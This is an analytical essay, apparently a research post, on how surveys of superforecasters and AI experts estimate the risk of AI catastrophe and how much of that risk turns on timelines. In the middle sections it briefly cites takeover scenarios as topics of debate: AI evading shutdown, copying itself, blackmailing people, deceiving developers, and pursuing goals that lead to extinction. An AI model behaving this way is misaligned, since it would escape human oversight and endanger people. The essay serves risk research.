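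The same problem affects the group's figures for May 2023. With a timeline factor of 80%, the medians for the premises imply a conditional risk of about 0.26%, while the stated total of 1% implies 1.25%. When Good Judgment asked the group for the risk from AGI in a single question, the median answer was 6%. That answer may be higher partly because there were no intermediate steps to multiply. But the question also assumed a more capable kind of AI and allowed until 2200 for the catastrophe, so the comparison can't show how much the six-step format lowered the estimate.

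## What survey panels answer when told to assume advanced AI

The six-step format may have pushed Carlsmith's forecasters toward low answers, so it helps to look at people who gave the conditional risk in a single answer. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the organizers told participants to assume that advanced AI had arrived by 2070 and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports the medians:

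| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| World GDP passes the 115% threshold by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The first row is lower than the tournament's main results of 0.38% and 3% because it covers only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also answered the follow-up. Twenty-three experts answered the other two questions.

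When told to assume AGI, the superforecasters raised their median to 1%, more than four times their estimate without the assumption. Doubt about timelines had therefore lowered their original estimate, but 1% is still far below the 5% threshold. If most of them thought like Ada, the median should have risen to something like 50%. The AI experts' median tripled to just above 5%.

### How much of the disagreement was about timelines

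When the two groups were told to assume AGI, the gap between their estimates of catastrophe narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold, which leaves 82% of it on a log scale. Most of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how dangerous AGI would be.

When both groups assumed rapid economic growth, the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates shrank to threefold, half the original gap on a log scale. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% whether they assumed AGI or rapid growth, but the experts thought extinction half as likely after rapid growth as after AGI. The experts may have reasoned that companies wouldn't use AI widely enough to cause such growth unless people could control it.

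With so few experts, though, the difference between sixfold and threefold could easily be noise. Grace and colleagues cite 95% confidence intervals for the tournament's main medians of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals overlap slightly.

Looking only at the best scorers narrows the gap between superforecasters and AI experts more than assuming AGI does. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, a gap of less than threefold. But the top fifth of experts is only five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly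 small social group whose members often discuss forecasts together. Their scores may reflect how well they know each other more than how well they judge AI.

The two groups also disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. The organizers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several global risks, and both gave AI the largest share.

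### Risk outside the assumed scenarios

Without the follow-up survey's conditional questions, we would have had to estimate these groups' conditional risk by dividing their overall estimate by the timeline factor. Their answers to those questions let us check how accurate that would have been. The timeline factors come from the same survey. Superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and the growth threshold 3.75%, and experts gave the growth threshold 15%.

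| Group and assumption | Conditional risk from division | Conditional risk they stated | Share of their overall risk inside the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 1.7% | 1% | 58% |
| Superforecasters, growth | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| AI experts, growth | 13% | 3% | 23% |

For the growth test, division gives the superforecasters a conditional risk of 6%, six times the 1% they actually stated. The 6% figure is above the 5% threshold and would make the timeline share 54%, so by both tests, their low estimate would have been due mainly to doubt about timelines. The stated 1% is below the threshold and gives a timeline share of 42%.

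As the last column shows, much of the superforecasters' overall 0.225% risk falls outside the scenarios they were told to assume. Multiplying 3.75% by 1% gives 0.0375%, only a sixth of the overall risk. The other five-sixths must come from futures in which world GDP doesn't pass the threshold by 2070. For AGI, 13% times 1% is 0.13%, which leaves 42% of the risk outside the scenario.

Some of that remaining risk could come from AI that falls short of AGI, and some from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100. The superforecasters had good reason to consider AGI arriving that late, since in the tournament itself they thought AGI far more likely to exist by 2100 than by 2050.

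These calculations use medians, and the product of medians needn't equal the median of the product, so the shares are rough. The 3.75% is also doubtful. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that putting the superforecasters' own forecasts into Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines gives a median date of around 2090 for transformative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance they gave of reaching the growth threshold by 2100. If the timeline factor were higher, more of their risk would fall inside the scenario, and division would overstate the conditional risk by less.

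### A question that didn't mention AI as the cause

Hadshar labels all these figures as extinction risk from AI, but the organizers worded the question differently in the two surveys. In the tournament, they asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". In the follow-up, they told people to assume AGI and asked, "What is the probability of human extinction", without naming a cause or a population threshold.

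The follow-up question didn't specify a cause, which could matter a lot because the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. Someone who read the question literally could have answered 1% without thinking that AGI added any danger.

It's hard to tell how many did. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.09%, which suggests that other causes account for little of the 1%. But adding their 0.38% for AI still gives less than half of their estimate for all causes. They may have had further causes in mind, or the medians for separate causes may not sum to the median for all causes.

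The follow-up had no survivor threshold in its definition of extinction, which should have had the opposite effect. Under the tournament's definition, humanity counted as extinct even if 4,000 people survived. Someone who read the follow-up literally would have counted only outcomes with no survivors, and so should have given a lower probability.

The superforecasters' estimate of conditional risk under the tournament's definition could therefore be below 1% or somewhat above it. It would exceed 5% only if the new wording had lowered their estimate by more than four-fifths, which seems unlikely.

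### Slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about catastrophes that AI directly causes and catastrophes from any source. Panelists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from AI in two scenarios for progress up to 2030. The median expert answered:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
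| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary describes the slow scenario as a world where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and the rapid one as a world where it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues described the slow scenario in much more detail in LEAP's 2025 report. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would have taken an experienced person eight hours in 2025. It can resolve most customer complaints, book a family vacation as well as a discerning travel agent, and make a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people. Human researchers still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.

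In the rapid scenario described in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Both scenarios are about what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

Neither scenario specifies what happens after 2030. AGI could still arrive in 2045 after slow progress, and in LEAP's eighth wave the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The 2% therefore includes the risk from advanced AI that arrives after 2030. The 10% is the risk if very capable AI arrives by 2030, earlier than most of the panel expects AGI.

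### What the fivefold difference means

The institute describes the result as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but that figure applies only to someone who starts out certain that progress will be slow, and hardly anyone does. For a forecaster who sees rapid progress, the relevant increase is from her current estimate.

In LEAP's first wave, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the best match for 2030 and 28% to choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If we treat those shares as probabilities and assume that the risk after moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk estimate for 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. Learning that progress had been rapid would multiply that estimate by roughly 1.3 to 2.6.

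Those shares are panelists' predictions of how many of their colleagues would choose each scenario, not probabilities that the scenarios will happen. The two can differ widely, just as a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may be almost certain of winning. The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected.

Readers also criticized the scenarios. The lowest option was slow progress, and one critic thought even that came close to AGI. One of the survey's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected AI to stall could choose "slow". He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists who assume slow progress may therefore picture very different worlds. If most of them picture the capable assistant in the description, their 2% estimate is probably higher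 than it would be for a world where AI stalls, so the fivefold difference understates how much capable AI adds to the risk.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this known problem with elections and the economy. With AI, rapid progress might come with an arms race between countries, and the race might cause some of the harm. A government deciding whether to slow AI down would need to know how much of the risk comes from each. Someone who has seen rapid progress and only wants to know how worried to be can leave the two combined, because a race that usually comes with rapid progress should also raise her estimate. Still, both optimists and pessimists on the panel suggested that rapid progress adds to the risk directly, writing that it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

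### Comparing LEAP with the tournament

The median LEAP expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 after rapid progress, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. If the difference was similar in the tournament's follow-up, people who read the extinction question literally gave answers about 50% higher than their estimates of the risk from AI. Even with separate questions, panelists disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others saw large risks that had little to do with AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI after rapid progress and about 30% after slow progress.

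LEAP's 10% is for a global catastrophe, so it isn't comparable to the follow-up's figures for extinction. The tournament's AI experts thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a global catastrophe. If the same ratio applied to LEAP, its median expert would put the chance of extinction after rapid progress at 2.5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the AI experts' 6% in the follow-up.

The tournament's AI experts gave a global catastrophe a 12% chance without being told to assume anything about AI progress. LEAP's median expert gave it a lower chance even when told to assume rapid progress. The choice of experts can apparently matter as much as the scenario they consider.

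For catastrophes on this scale, the institute's summary includes only the experts' medians. It gives answers from both experts and superforecasters for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the general public at 35%. Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction in the tournament, but they don't seem to think AI is harmless. They may expect most AI disasters to fall far short of extinction.

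Some LEAP panelists expected that, reasoning that a smaller disaster would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

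LEAP provides better evidence than the tournament that expectations about timing can keep an estimate low. The median expert's estimate is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so the scenario determines whether it falls below the 5% threshold. But these estimates are for a global catastrophe, and the estimate for extinction might well stay below 5% in both scenarios.

### AI researchers who assumed human-level machines

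Grace and colleagues put both kinds of question to AI researchers in October 2023. They told 2,704 researchers to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. The researchers then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also received one of three questions that didn't tell them to assume such machines. Grace and colleagues give the exact wordings, shortened here:

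| Question | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Assuming that the machines will exist should raise these estimates or leave them about the same. The median was the same as in the second row, perhaps because most AI researchers already expected such machines eventually and the assumption didn't specify a date. But the mean was lower with the assumption. The format may explain this, since people dividing 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones.

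In the last row, the median for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. It can't be more likely, because losing control is one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance because the 2022 survey also found medians of 5% and 10%. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

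Doubt about timelines could matter most for the question with a 100-year limit. The later of the researchers' two forecasts, for the automation of every occupation, reached 50% in 2116, so even on that forecast the timeline factor for the next hundred years is slightly over 50%. Dividing the median of 5% by that factor gives a conditional risk of at most about 10%. Doubt about timelines could therefore have roughly halved the typical researcher's estimate, which is too small an effect for that researcher to hold a view like Ada's.

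When told to assume advanced AI, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so about 42% still gave it less. A majority also gave at least 5% on the 100-year question, so fewer than half were below 5% there. If the two questions described the same outcome, assuming arrival would have reduced the share below 5% by fewer than eight percentage points. The questions are worded differently, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign of a large group whose estimates were low just because they doubted the timeline.

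Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts also moved 13 years earlier for when AI could do every task and 48 years earlier for every occupation. The median answers on extinction and loss of control didn't change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither question had a deadline, so an earlier arrival should raise the risk only if it makes AI more dangerous, and researchers apparently didn't think it did. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist, even fell from 14% to 9%.

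Earlier surveys suggest that the conditional estimate was fairly stable. Its median was also 5% in 2016. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in which 524 AI researchers gave a median of 2% for the same kind of outcome. All these answers are at least three years old and predate most of the progress that made people revise their timelines.

### Percentages and odds

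Wording can change estimates of small risks by far more than any of the assumptions above. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, and according to Grace and colleagues, the answers differed almost a millionfold. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

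Someone who rarely deals with small probabilities may type 5% to mean "unlikely", because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100. A list of rare events shows how much smaller a probability can be. But it may also make 5% seem absurd, so it isn't obvious which version of the question comes closer to what people believe.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers would be less susceptible than the graduates, because they have more quantitative training. The researchers who had thought most about AI risk also tended to give higher numbers, which suggests that more examples of rare events wouldn't lower their answers drastically. Superforecasters have even more practice with small probabilities and were willing to give them, putting extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%.

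In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates, though Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. The experiment with the graduates supports their objection, at least for the general public, so we can infer little from a member of the public who says 5%.

The problem is less serious for comparisons between two answers from the same person. A forecaster might put the risk at 0.2%, or at 1% assuming AGI. If examples of rare events made her divide all her answers by ten, she would say 0.02% and 0.1%, and assuming AGI would still multiply her estimate by five. But if the examples had the same effect on someone whose conditional risk was 20%, it would fall to 2%, and she would no longer count as a person whose low estimate depended on timelines.

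## The delay between advanced AI and catastrophe

Most of the conditional estimates so far count only catastrophes that happen by a fixed year, such as 2070 or 2100. They therefore depend on a third quantity, the time between the arrival of advanced AI and any catastrophe.

### Splitting the conditional risk

Suppose advanced AI arrives before the deadline. Let E, the eventual risk, be the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe. Let D be the probability that the catastrophe comes before the deadline, if it comes at all. Then

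R = E × D

and, with no leftover risk, P = T × E × D.

Two more invented forecasters, Gita and Hugo, agree about arrival and about the overall risk by 2100:

| | Arrival by 2100 (T) | Eventual risk (E) | Catastrophe comes by 2100 (D) | Overall estimate for 2100 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 90% | 1% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Hugo | 90% | 40% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

Hugo thinks advanced AI is almost as dangerous as Ada does. With a distant enough deadline, his estimate would rise to at least 36%, while Gita's would stay at about 1%. Making arrival certain raises both estimates only to 1%, which is why both seem to resemble Ben.

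D is larger if the AI arrives early. If Hugo expects any catastrophe to come at least 50 years after the AI arrives, its arrival in 2030 could raise his estimate for 2100 far above 1%, even though he had always been nearly certain that it would arrive by 2100.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 to follow up its 2022 tournament. As *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid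 for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned group.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarize that person's views. The organizers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below a million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

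The skeptics' median estimate for 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The lowest final estimate in the concerned group, 2.4%, was still above the skeptics' highest, 2%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI that spring. In a closing survey, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

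### Both groups expected powerful AI

Participants also gave probabilities for a list of possible situations in 2100, including one where nobody had developed "powerful AI". This meant AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as developed once over 60% of a panel of US economists agreed that someone had developed it. The skeptics' median probability of no powerful AI was 10% and the concerned group's was 12%, so their timeline factors were 90% and 88%.

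80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* also gives a figure of "around 90%" for both groups. This figure comes from the 22 people in the collaboration, but the article lists it directly after the tournament's extinction estimates, so a reader could easily attribute it to the tournament's much larger panels.

Dividing the skeptics' 0.12% estimate of catastrophe by their 90% probability of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of 0.13%. Their timeline share is ln 0.90 / ln 0.0012, or 1.6%, so doubt that powerful AI will arrive explains almost none of their low estimate. It also explains none of the gap between the groups, because the skeptics thought powerful AI slightly more likely than the concerned participants did.

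Counting only widely deployed AI changes this only a little. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. Excluding that possibility lowers their timeline factor to about 70% and raises the timeline share to about 5%.

As in the tournament's follow-up, the growth test is misleading here. The median skeptic put the chance of 15% growth in world GDP by 2070 at 2% (the concerned group's median was 43%). Ignoring the difference in dates, that would suggest a conditional risk of about 6%. But the organizers also asked directly how such growth would change the estimates. Four skeptics said it wouldn't change theirs, and two would have lowered theirs. Ash (an alias), one of the two skeptics for whom growth mattered most, would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to only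 0.5%.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main areas of disagreement. Only one, how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain, is mostly about delay. Skeptics thought that AI able to do 95% of cognitive work would still leave a long tail of important tasks undone, as happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. The concerned participants replied that AI could speed up AI research and could act in the physical world by bribing or blackmailing people.

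Kim, a skeptic, questioned that speed-up, pointing out that rich companies could already hire many more researchers but choose not to, so AI researchers that cost as much as people might not speed anything up. Xander, from the concerned group, answered that skilled researchers are hard to find and train, and that copies of an AI would cost far less. Another skeptic, Dean, objected that the copies would need new data centers and chip factories, which take years to build.

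The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone, which affects the eventual risk. Skeptics thought such goals were a small part of the very large range an AI could have. One skeptic, Gus, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15% and noted that some other skeptics considered that high. The concerned participants thought almost any ambitious goal could lead an AI to take the resources people need.

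The two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, but that explains only part of the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median estimate was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

Finally, skeptics expected society to respond well. James compared people to an immune system that would react once an AI did something bad. He also mentioned a "warning paradox": his forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work on the problem. The concerned participants replied that regulation usually comes years after the first harm and competition would push developers to take risks in the meantime.

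Some skeptics combined doubts about speed with doubts about the outcome. In one call Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake, a skeptic, whether Blake thought that AI capable of killing everyone would not arrive this century, or that it would arrive but do no harm. Blake answered, "I don't discount either scenario." Blake also compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car will crash within one particular tenth of a mile. This argument concerns D and would be much weaker if the deadline were a thousand years away.

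### When AI would displace people

The groups' views on timing differed most when the organizers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. By then, AI would have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

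The skeptics therefore expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work about 350 years or more before it dominated them. If an existential catastrophe would require AI that powerful, doubt about timelines may explain much more than 1.6% of their low estimate. It would explain more than half only if they gave such AI less than about a 3.5% chance of existing by 2100. In the survey they gave a year but not this probability, so we can't tell whether it would be that low.

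James, at least, was thinking largely about the deadline. He told a concerned participant that his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AI would need time to become capable, more time to become misaligned, and still more to kill everyone.

Evidence that dangerous AI had come early would also have raised some skeptics' estimates substantially. The organizers asked what would happen to their estimates if METR, or a similar group, found by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. Gus's estimate would have risen from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim's from 0.02% to 5%. Kim explained that "real danger lies ahead in the next 70 years" if this can happen by 2030. But two other skeptics wouldn't have changed their estimates, and most of the rest would have changed theirs much less than Gus and Kim.

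### A longer horizon and a broader set of outcomes

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, a fall in the human population to below half its 2023 level, and a world in which people in the median country rate their well-being below 4 out of 10. (In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.) The median probability given to at least one of these outcomes was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group, so the two groups seem close to agreement.

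However, the comparison with the original estimates changes both the deadline and the outcomes. The survey also asked about the broader set by 2100, so we can change one at a time:

| | Skeptics | Concerned | Concerned estimate as a multiple of skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| Any of the severe outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

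Counting a broader set of outcomes multiplies the skeptics' estimate by 63, and extending the deadline then multiplies it by about four. On a log scale, the broader outcomes account for about three-quarters of both the rise in that estimate and the narrowing of the gap between the groups. Extending the deadline might matter more for extinction alone, but nobody asked for the probability of extinction within a thousand years.

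The skeptics' higher figures mostly reflect the chance of very low well-being. For 2100, their medians for the survey's three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.06%, and their median for a halving of the population was 1%. Very low well-being adds 6.5%, more than half of it from people deliberately using AI to do great harm, for example by building a surveillance state. People might recover from such conditions, so the 30% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe.

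### By 2100 and by 2200

The medians for separate periods show when each group expected these severe outcomes:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 raises the skeptics' estimate from 7.6% to about 20%, but raises the concerned group's only from 35% to about 38%. These sums of medians are rough, since the skeptics' three figures add up to about 40%, while their answer for the full thousand years implies 30%.

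Between 19% and 25% of the skeptics' risk falls before 2100, depending on which total we use, compared with nearly 90% of the concerned group's. For this broader set, the later dates explain between half and two-thirds of why the skeptics' estimate for 2100 is low, measured the same way as the timeline share. Doubt that powerful AI would exist by 2100 explains at most 4%. Hugo's view therefore seems fairly common among these skeptics for misery and mass death, but we can't tell from the survey whether they thought the same about extinction.

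The thousand-year answers deserve much less confidence than the others. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, and many participants called their own long-range answers speculative. The organizers also chose the skeptics for their low estimates and good arguments, so we can't tell from these 11 how common Hugo's view is among people who say 1% or less.

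### When slow harm is good news

A delay is a reason for optimism if it lowers the eventual risk. Smaller disasters might come first and prompt people to fix the problem, as James and some of Carlsmith's reviewers expected. Researchers would also have longer to learn how to control AI. In that case, slow harm lowers E as well as D, and some of the catastrophes that an estimate for 2100 leaves out will never happen.

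But a delay postpones catastrophe, rather than preventing it, only if the danger keeps growing and people don't use the time to stop it. One skeptic raised their estimate slightly after considering that people might become unable to live without AI, which would make them less likely to restrict it. Pascal, from the concerned group, described a future in which years of rapid growth leave very few people living in remote places and give AI excellent information about where they are. Remote populations would then no longer be one of the main obstacles to extinction.

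Spread evenly over each period, the skeptics' figures come to about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the following century and 2.4% per century after that. They apparently expected the danger to fall sharply after 2200, perhaps because people would have learned to live with AI. Yet their total over the thousand years was only ten percentage points below the concerned group's, so on these outcomes they seem to have been more optimistic about when the harm would come than about whether it would.

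It also matters whether the deadline applies to the deaths or to the point after which nobody can prevent them. One skeptic raised their estimate after noticing that an economic collapse before 2100 could count even if extinction followed in 2120 or 2220. A question that counted only deaths by 2100 would exclude that later extinction, even though people would have had to act before 2100 to prevent it.

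## Sceptics whose reasons must be read from their arguments

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration answered enough questions to show how much of their doubt was about timelines. Most public skeptics write essays and give interviews in which they offer one probability or none. We can't calculate that share for them, but their arguments can still show which factor they doubt.

### Supposing that advanced AI existed tomorrow

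To classify each reason a sceptic gives, we can suppose that advanced AI, under a stated definition, existed tomorrow. If the reason would no longer lower the risk of catastrophe, it concerns the timeline factor, T. If it would lower the risk as much as before, it concerns the conditional risk, R. If it would lower the risk by less, it belongs partly to each.

The argument that AI can't learn a new job from a few examples, for example, is about T, because it would be false if AI with that ability existed tomorrow. The argument that people would switch off a dangerous system would still apply then, so it is about R. A shortage of computer chips affects both, because it could delay advanced AI and limit how many copies ran at once after it arrived.

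As in Fay's case, the result can depend on how "arrival" is defined. Suppose a sceptic says AI will take decades to spread through the economy. If "arrival" means that world GDP grows by 15% in a year, this argument lowers T. If it means that a laboratory has built a system able to do any job, the same argument lowers R, because people would have decades to find problems before the system ran anything important.

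This method lets us sort a skeptic's reasons but not weigh them. With Garfinkel, as with Thorstad and Wallace, we could check the weights against numbers, but most public skeptics haven't given enough numbers for us to do that.

### An argument about timelines alone

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) answered the timeline question in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. It put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. "Transformative AGI" was its term for what the contest called AGI, which had to cost no more than human labor.

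They reached that figure by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. They gave a 40% chance that AI could be trained without relying mostly on slow, one-at-a-time trials in the real world, and a 16% chance that computers would be cheap enough to run the resulting system for $25 an hour. Those three steps multiply to 3.8%, and the first five to about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then allowed a 62% chance that something such as a war over Taiwan or a pandemic would derail progress, which leaves about 0.4%.

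None of these obstacles would make transformative AGI safer if it existed tomorrow, so the argument concerns T alone. Someone could accept the whole argument and still agree with Ada that advanced AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The 0.4% is also a poor guide to when dangerous AI might exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require far more than a superhuman AGI that is expensive to run, or a cheap one that is good at some tasks and bad at others. Sanders wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected AGI to come well before transformative AGI. A superhuman system that cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify as transformative, and any catastrophe it caused would count as leftover risk.

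One of their own steps could hide such a catastrophe. A critic noticed that when they estimated the chance of a derailing pandemic, they sometimes assumed that AGI already existed and might help someone create the virus. Sanders defended the assumption because he expected AGI to come first. But the calculation would then count an AI-made pandemic only as a reason to lower T.

Another critic thought the estimate required too many things to go right separately, when better algorithms, for example, might make up for expensive computers. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives about 3% instead of the correct 50%. One of the two authors replied that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the later ones had already been raised to reflect that progress.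 The author also argued that the need for real-world practice would slow AI down. He said self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, because simulations are imperfect and crashes are expensive.

If the critic is right, dividing other people's estimates by this 0.4% would make their conditional risks look far too high. The paper also came out before most timeline forecasts moved to much earlier dates.

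Sanders has other reasons for doubt that concern R. He wrote that he was one of two domain experts in a "skeptical group". This was almost certainly the group that Rosenberg and colleagues recruited, since nine of that group's 11 members were superforecasters. He suggested that the group could rely on historical precedent. Nobody has ever built AGI or superintelligence, which is a reason for a lower T. He also pointed out that no technology has ever been able to kill everyone, and that nothing capable of killing over a million people has been cheap and easy to copy. Supply chains have never been automated enough for machines to sustain themselves, and no hacker could take over all the world's technology at once. The last four points would still be true on the day AGI arrived, although AGI might soon change some of them.

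### An argument about danger alone

According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Quintin Pope won a $50,000 first prize in the same contest with an essay about the danger from AI. He criticized the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes capable in many new areas while its behavior diverges from human values. In late 2023 he and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

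One of their main arguments is that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Developers would still have that advantage if advanced AI built from neural networks existed tomorrow, so this is a reason for a low R. Pope's criticism of the sharp left turn is another, because an AI whose values stay close to what its developers intended is safer whenever it arrives.

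Belrose and Pope's 1% has no deadline, and they gave no separate probability for advanced AI. But if only advanced AI could cause extinction, their conditional risk could exceed 5% only if they gave such AI less than a 20% chance of ever existing. It would be odd for them to think that, since they wrote an essay on how to control it. They therefore seem to be like Ben, although nobody can calculate their exact timeline share.

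Byrnes is much more pessimistic. The choice between his view and theirs depends mainly on whether the methods that control today's neural networks would still work on far more capable ones, and evidence that advanced AI is coming sooner doesn't settle that. If developers can read every number in a network but don't know what the numbers mean, they may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them.

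### LeCun's two arguments depend on each other

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He also argues that people can build future AI systems that obey the objectives people give them. The first argument seems to be about T and the second about R.

But the first argument lowers T only for language models. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a different design, so he evidently thinks human-level AI is possible. Someone who expects the new design to work within ten years could agree with him about language models and still have a high T.

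In LeCun's design, the AI uses a model of the world to predict what each possible action would do. It scores the predicted outcomes and chooses the action with the best score. Designers fix part of the scoring permanently, so training can't change it, and they could use this part to rule out dangerous behavior. Those rules would make the AI safer even if it existed tomorrow.

But they would do so only if the designers had chosen the right rules. An AI that minimized its cost function perfectly could still do great harm if those rules left out something people care about. LeCun is in effect disputing Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use. A company could also build a more dangerous design because it was cheaper or worked better.

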